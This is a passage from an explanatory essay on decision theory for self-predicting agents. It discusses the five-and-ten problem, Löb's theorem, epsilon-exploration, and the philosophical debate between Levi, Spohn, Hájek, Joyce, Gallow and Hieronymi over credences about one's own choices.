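The standard logics of belief have the last three conditions and also assume that the agent never believes a contradiction. Ahrenbach shows that they fail if the first condition is added. Let P be a contradiction. By assumption the agent does not believe P, so "if I believe P, then P" is vacuously true. This is a theorem of the logic, so the agent believes it. By Löb's theorem, the agent then believes P, contrary to the assumption. The standard logics of knowledge also fail. They assume that whatever the agent knows is true, so the agent knows "if I know P, then P" for every P, and by Löb's theorem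 it knows every P.

Ahrenbach keeps the principles that knowledge is true, that an agent believes what it knows, and that its beliefs are consistent, but he replaces positive introspection with a weaker requirement called *reasonable belief*. Under this requirement, an agent believes P only if its beliefs leave open the possibility that it knows P. He avoids the stronger requirement that the agent believe that it knows P, because this would bring positive introspection back.

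A small model shows that Löb's theorem fails in the new logic. In the actual situation, the agent considers only a second situation possible, and P is false there. In the second situation, the agent would consider only that situation possible, so it would not believe P. "If I believe P, then P" is therefore true in the second situation, so in the actual situation the agent believes this conditional but does not believe P.

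This change doesn't solve the problem of the false "if" part, because "implies" in Ahrenbach's logics is still material implication. An agent that knows A=2 therefore still knows "A=1 implies U=1000000", and can derive this without positive introspection. If such an agent chose the action with the highest payoff it could derive, Nesov's contradiction would apply to it unchanged.

The change does block the other kind of failure, in which an agent takes the 5 because S proves "box P implies P" and therefore P. Even so, a designer cannot simply adopt the weaker logic for an agent that searches for proofs in PA. Positive introspection holds for provability in PA because PA can check its own proofs, so if the agent gives it up, its beliefs are no longer the theorems of a theory like PA. The argument that two FairBots cooperate would also no longer work. Ahrenbach presents his logics as a complement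 to Critch's use of Löb's theorem, for agents with imperfect information about an external world. He leaves open whether agents built on these logics would cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, a forum post, changes the logic more radically. The new logic assigns probabilities, or ranges of probability, to mathematical sentences and allows a form of Löb-like reasoning about itself. It also works for inconsistent sets of axioms, which the post describes as important for the kind of counterfactuals UDT needs. An agent that had proved A=2 could in principle add "A=1" to its axioms and still find some payoffs more probable than others, whereas classical logic would make every payoff provable.

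## Degrees of belief about one's own choice

An agent can also compare its actions using probabilities instead of proofs. The usual method is to calculate each action's *conditional expected utility*, which is the average payoff the agent expects given that it takes the action. Philosophers call the theory that recommends this evidential decision theory. The probability of a payoff u given an action a is a ratio:

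P(U=u | A=a) = P(U=u and A=a) / P(A=a).

If the agent in the five-and-ten problem is certain it will take the 10, then P(A=1), the probability that it takes the 5, is 0. The probability that A=1 and U=5 is also 0, so the conditional probability P(U=5 | A=1) is 0/0, which is undefined. The agent therefore has no payoff for taking the 5 that it can compare with the 10. An agent that uses classical logic also lacks a sensible comparison, because once it has refuted an action, it can prove that the action leads to any payoff.

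Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent's certainty about its own action is especially hard to avoid in standard probability theory, which gives every logical truth probability 1. The code of `agent()` determines its action A, so an agent that met this standard and knew its own code would be certain of A. An agent with limited reasoning ability may or may not work out its action.

### Very small probabilities

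One common reply is that no agent is ever completely certain of its action, because even if it knows its code perfectly, it can't be sure that its hardware will run the code correctly. Every action then has a positive probability, so the ratio is defined. But for an action the agent is unlikely to take, the ratio's value depends on the rare cases in which the agent does take it, and those may not resemble an ordinary choice.

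Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The same can happen with the two bills. Suppose an agent is almost certain to take the 5. It thinks it would take the 10 only after such damage, which has a probability of one in a million and would leave it with −100 overall. Its expected utility for taking the 10 is then

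(0.000001 × −100) / 0.000001 = −100.

Taking the 5 is worth 5, so the agent takes it, as it expected. The result would still be −100 even if the damage had a probability of one in a trillion, because the probability cancels out.

The same mistake can make a bad action look good. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines a person who is rewarded for closing their eyes unintentionally and punished for closing them on purpose. The person sensibly decides to keep them open. If their eyes close, it will probably be by accident, so closing them has a high conditional expected utility. Schwarz concludes that "closing one's eyes" is the wrong description of the option. Counting only deliberate closing would avoid the mistake. But the agent in the cosmic-ray example never expects to take the 10 deliberately, so if it counted only deliberate actions, taking the 10 would have probability 0 and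 the ratio would again be 0/0.

Uncertainty about which problem it faces doesn't help the agent much. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent that is 95% certain it is in the five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious argument about the 95% case. Suppose the argument values the 10 at 0 in that case, and the agent values both bills correctly in the other 5%. The agent then values taking the 10 at 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, far less than the 5 it expects from taking the other bill.

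Another way to avoid dividing by zero is to treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. Hájek prefers this approach in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. An agent certain to take the 10 could still give U=5 a probability of 1 conditional on A=1. But something has to supply that number, and the agent needs a reason to prefer it to a spurious one.

### Exploration

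Demski and Garrabrant also consider *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability, epsilon. Suppose the agent with the damaged circuits also takes the 10 at random 1% of the time. Its estimate becomes

(0.01 × 10 + 0.000001 × −100) / 0.010001 ≈ 9.99.

The ordinary cases now far outnumber the faults, so the agent learns that the 10 is worth taking. If it plays similar games often enough, it can base its estimates on payoffs it has received.

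This works only if the agent can't tell when it is about to explore. If it knew that it wasn't exploring, it would treat exploration as a separate case that gives no evidence about ordinary choices. A fault would again be the only way it could take the 10, and its estimate would return to −100.

According to Demski and Garrabrant, a good way to keep exploration unpredictable is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do. This is the diagonal rule with high probability in place of proof. If "too sure" means more than 99%, an agent that is 99.5% sure it will take the 5 takes the 10 instead, so its confidence was misplaced. The diagonal rule never applies if S is sound, but exploration has to happen occasionally for the agent to learn from it.

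Their main objection is that taking an action unpredictably can have different consequences from taking it reliably. In their example, an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. An exploratory theft might turn out well for the agent, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. But the agent would lose the job if it had a policy of stealing. An agent that learned only from its exploratory thefts would therefore overestimate the value of stealing.

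As in Garrabrant's example of the twins, the problem comes from something outside the agent that predicts or resembles it. A predictor can also announce its prediction. If the agent always does the opposite of what it hears, even an accurate predictor cannot tell it the truth. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes more generally that if an agent is free to choose, it is not always possible to predict its action, even with full information about the agent and its situation and no randomness in its decisions. If the agent instead goes along with some of the predictions it hears, the predictor can steer it by choosing which of them to announce, as Demski and Garrabrant observe.

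### The case against credences about one's own acts

Philosophers had been arguing since the 1970s about whether a person who is still deciding can have such probabilities. They call a person's degree of belief a *credence*. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that while you deliberate about whether to have red or white wine, you should not assign any credence to choosing the red. Other people may assign one, and you may do so before you start deliberating or after you finish.

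Levi (2007) separates two theses in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. The weak thesis is that you must regard each of your options as a *serious possibility*, meaning one compatible with everything you fully believe. The strong thesis is that you should not assign probabilities to your options. The weak thesis doesn't prevent division by zero, because Levi allows a serious possibility to have probability 0. For example, the proportion of heads in an infinite series of fair coin tosses could fail to converge to one half, although the probability of this is 0.

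Levi's argument for the strong thesis uses bets. Applied to the two bills, it runs as follows:

1. You prefer the 10 to the 5. Someone offers you a bet that pays 100 if you take the 10.
2. You can combine the bet with either action. If the bet costs 99, buying it and taking the 10 leaves you 1 better off than taking the 10 alone. The same reasoning works for any price below 100.
3. So your fair price for the bet is 100, and your fair betting rate on taking the 10 is 1.
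4. If your credence is your fair betting rate, you are certain that you will take the 10.
5. By the weak thesis, taking the 5 is then no longer one of your options.
6. The only options left are those that the principles of rational choice permit, so the principles have nothing to rule out.

Levi sees no contradiction in this conclusion, since a person can believe they have only one option. But he thinks that principles of choice should sometimes rule out an option, so he rejects the credences that lead to step 6. He allows that a person could have probabilities for their own acts that they don't use to calculate expected utility, but he thinks these are useless for deliberation.

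One of the two arguments Hájek quotes from a 1977 paper by Spohn is also about bets. Suppose someone offers you a bet that you will take the 5. If you would gain 6 by winning, you should accept the bet and take the 5, for a total of 11. If you would gain only 4, you should refuse the bet and take the 10. It makes no difference whether you risk 1 or 100 to gain 6, although the odds are very different. Your willingness to bet therefore reflects how much you want the money, not how likely you think you are to take the 5. If credences are fair betting rates, you have no credence about your own act.

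Spohn's other argument concerns what a model of a decision should contain:

1. What matters in a decision is how much you like each act, which depends on what you think would result from it and how much you would like that.
2. The probability that you will perform the act plays no part in this.
3. So neither your choices nor your preferences reveal such a probability.
4. A decision model should contain only the beliefs and desires that choices and preferences can reveal.
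5. So it should not contain probabilities for acts.

### Replies from Hájek and Joyce

Hájek rejects the premise, common to both arguments about bets, that credences are betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he might lie awake worrying about it. The bet changes the probability of the event, so it can't measure the earlier probability. James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, also attacks this premise in his reply to Levi, *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), where he argues that Levi relies on a flawed model of how to measure belief.

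Hájek finds other gaps in Levi's reasoning. A rational person need not be certain of choosing rationally, because the evidence for their own rationality is never conclusive and they might slip at the last moment. Even someone who was certain of it might not know which option is rational until they deliberate. Being certain that you will choose the red wine also does not make you unable to choose the white. Levi's argument works only if "available" means "compatible with your beliefs", but Hájek thinks it more natural to call an option available if you are able to take it.

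Hájek replies to Spohn's second argument by saying that probabilities for acts do play a part in some decision theories. Evidential decision theory, as usually formulated, divides by them. Even if they played no part, it would not follow that people don't have them. He also argues that the ban would rule out other beliefs. If you believe your twin will choose as you do, a credence about your twin's choice would give you one about your own, so you could have neither. Proof-searching agents face the same difficulty with their copies.

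*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) discusses a case, due to Andy Egan, in which your credence about your own act affects what you should expect from it. You are considering shooting a tyrant. Hitting him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. You may have a brain lesion that would make you miss, and people with the lesion are more likely to shoot. You initially think there is a 30% chance that you have it, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The chance of a lesion would be 75% if you were certain to shoot, making shooting worth −5, and 12.5% if you were certain not to, making shooting worth 7.5.

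Joyce's answer is to keep deliberating until what you learn about your own inclinations no longer changes your estimates. Here that happens when you think the lesion is 50% likely and both acts are worth 0. His model of deliberation, taken from Brian Skyrms, gradually raises the probability of acts that are better than average and lowers that of the others. One of its rules multiplies the probability of each act by its utility and divides by the current average. If you start undecided between the two bills, the probability of taking the 5 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and so on. It approaches 0 but never reaches it, so you don't drop the option abruptly. Joyce also measures utility by what an act would cause, so he doesn't divide by the act's probability.

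Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that much of the dispute over whether agents can have credences about their own acts is about what "agent" and "credence" mean. Frank Ramsey, who first worked out the modern theory of credences, measured them by the bets a person would accept. Liu and Price show that this method cannot assign a credence to an act you are currently considering, because a bet on the act only adds a reward for doing it. But one could easily extend the model so that a person carries a digital assistant that estimates what they will do, and its estimates count among the person's own credences.

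They find more agreement on what Joyce calls the *Evidential Autonomy Thesis*, that a rational agent who is still deliberating may ignore any evidence about what it is likely to do. Joyce (2007) explains in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* that an agent's beliefs about its acts are closely tied to what causes those acts, so by deciding it can create new evidence that outweighs the old. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, similarly describes the disputed thesis as the view that it is irrational to take predictions of one's own choice into account. The thesis is about how to use a credence, and someone who accepts it can still admit that the credence exists.

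### Certain, but still up to you

In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow considers agents who learn about the future from an oracle. In one example, a bet on a fair coin costs 50 and pays 150 if the coin lands heads, but the oracle has said that it will land tails. If you used the coin's chances, the bet would be worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 50 = 25, and you would buy it despite knowing that you would lose. Gallow instead holds fixed everything that doesn't causally depend on your choice, including how the coin lands. The bet is then worth −50, and you refuse it.

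Gallow values an action by working out what it would bring about in each situation you might be in, then averaging the results, weighted by your credence in each situation. He doesn't divide by the probability of the action. In the five-and-ten problem, taking the 5 would bring about a payoff of 5 even in a situation where you actually take the 10, so you can be certain of taking the 10 and still value the 5 correctly.

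Another of Gallow's examples shows how such a theory differs from a search for moral arguments. Santa has put a toy in one of two gifts, yours or your sister's, and coal in the other. You may put a decorative sticker on either gift, and the oracle says that the one you choose contains the toy. If Slepnev's agent had the oracle's statement as an axiom, it could prove "if I put the sticker on my gift, I get the toy", and would put the sticker on its own gift. On Gallow's view, you have no reason to prefer either gift, because the sticker doesn't affect what is in them. The conditional is true, but it does not describe an effect of the sticker. Gallow's view has a drawback in problems that involve copies of the agent, because it holds a copy's action fixed, as causal graphs do.

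Gallow concedes that, under causal decision theory, what you should do sometimes depends on what you expect to do. If Death has predicted which of two cities you will visit and is waiting there, the theory implies that you should go to whichever city you think you are less likely to choose. He considers this a real problem, but an old one that arises even without an oracle.

In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) defends certainty about one's own choice more directly. She distinguishes the question of whether you will do something, which you answer with evidence, from the question of whether to do it, which you answer with reasons for and against. Answering the first does not answer the second, but she sees no need to forget one while considering the other. In what she calls the happy cases, you are certain that you will do what you have good reason to do. For example,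 you may be certain that you will marry your partner and still have to decide to do so.

Hieronymi answers the possible objection that you are certain only because you have already decided by describing a case in which the certainty comes from someone else. Your best friend, who knows you well, is sure that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend and believe it, but you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. Hieronymi argues that you need not suspend your belief as you work towards the decision, and that your growing conviction can only confirm it.

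Hieronymi holds that a decision is pointless when the outcome is *impervious* to it, which is different from the outcome being certain. If you have a 30% chance of developing a disease and nothing you do can affect it, the outcome is uncertain but there is nothing to decide. When you are certain what you will decide and think you should decide that way, the outcome is certain but still depends on your decision. Trouble arises when you predict that you will act against what you think you should do, as with a professor who has good reason to write a review but knows that he will put it off.

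### How far the replies carry over

Levi argues that if an agent is certain it will take the 10, taking the 5 is no longer a serious possibility and so isn't an option. In Nesov's argument, the agent keeps that option, because a proof of A=2 does not remove 1 from its list of possible actions. The problem is that the agent can then prove any statement of the form "if A=1, then ...", because the "if" part is false.

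Hájek's point about the white wine and Hieronymi's distinction between certain and impervious outcomes therefore answer Levi's argument but not Nesov's. Nesov's agent can already return 1, and its output depends on its reasoning, yet the contradiction follows. Rejecting bets as a measure of credence doesn't help either, since Nesov's argument involves no bets.

Hieronymi's happy cases have a counterpart in modal UDT, which can prove that it will take the 10 and then take it for a good reason. But a prediction can also match a decision made without a good reason. The agent in *Embedded Agency* proves that it will take the 5 and takes it, yet its only reason for rejecting the 10 comes from that proof. Demski and Garrabrant contrast this agent with a person who is certain to take the 10 and thinks "I'd have to be blind!" to take the 5. That thought may be absurd, but it is harmless because the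 person is right to take the 10. In Hieronymi's examples, the reasons for adopting the child do not depend on the friend's prediction.

Hájek observes that one can be certain of choosing rationally without knowing which choice is rational. This applies fully to proof-searching agents, since Slepnev's agent can know that it picks the highest promise it finds and still have to search for the promises. Hájek also notes that one may doubt one's own rationality, which applies only in part. Such doubt gives every action a positive probability, but the agent may then imagine taking the 10 only as the result of a fault.

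Gallow's method of valuing actions has the opposite strengths. It blocks the inference from a false "if" part, provided the agent already knows what each action would bring about. But it doesn't answer Levi, because an agent that is certain to take the 10 still regards taking the 5 as incompatible with its beliefs. The diagonal rule helps with both problems. If S is sound, S refutes no action, so every action remains compatible with what the agent has proved, much as Levi's weak thesis requires. Exploration conflicts with his strong thesis because it depends on the agent having probabilities for its actions. Levi would instead have the agent use only the probabilities of consequences given each action. That avoids dividing by zero, but the agent still needs a source for those conditional probabilities.

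Joyce's permission to ignore evidence about one's own act is harder to apply to a program than to a person. Ramsey, as Liu and Price quote him, thought that "If I do p, q will result" could be a material implication, like Nesov's moral arguments. He added that one does not try to discover whether p is true while deliberating, because one has the power to make it true or false. A person can avoid investigating the question, but an agent that searches every proof up to some length may find the answer. To ignore that answer safely, the agent would also have to ignore everything that follows from it.
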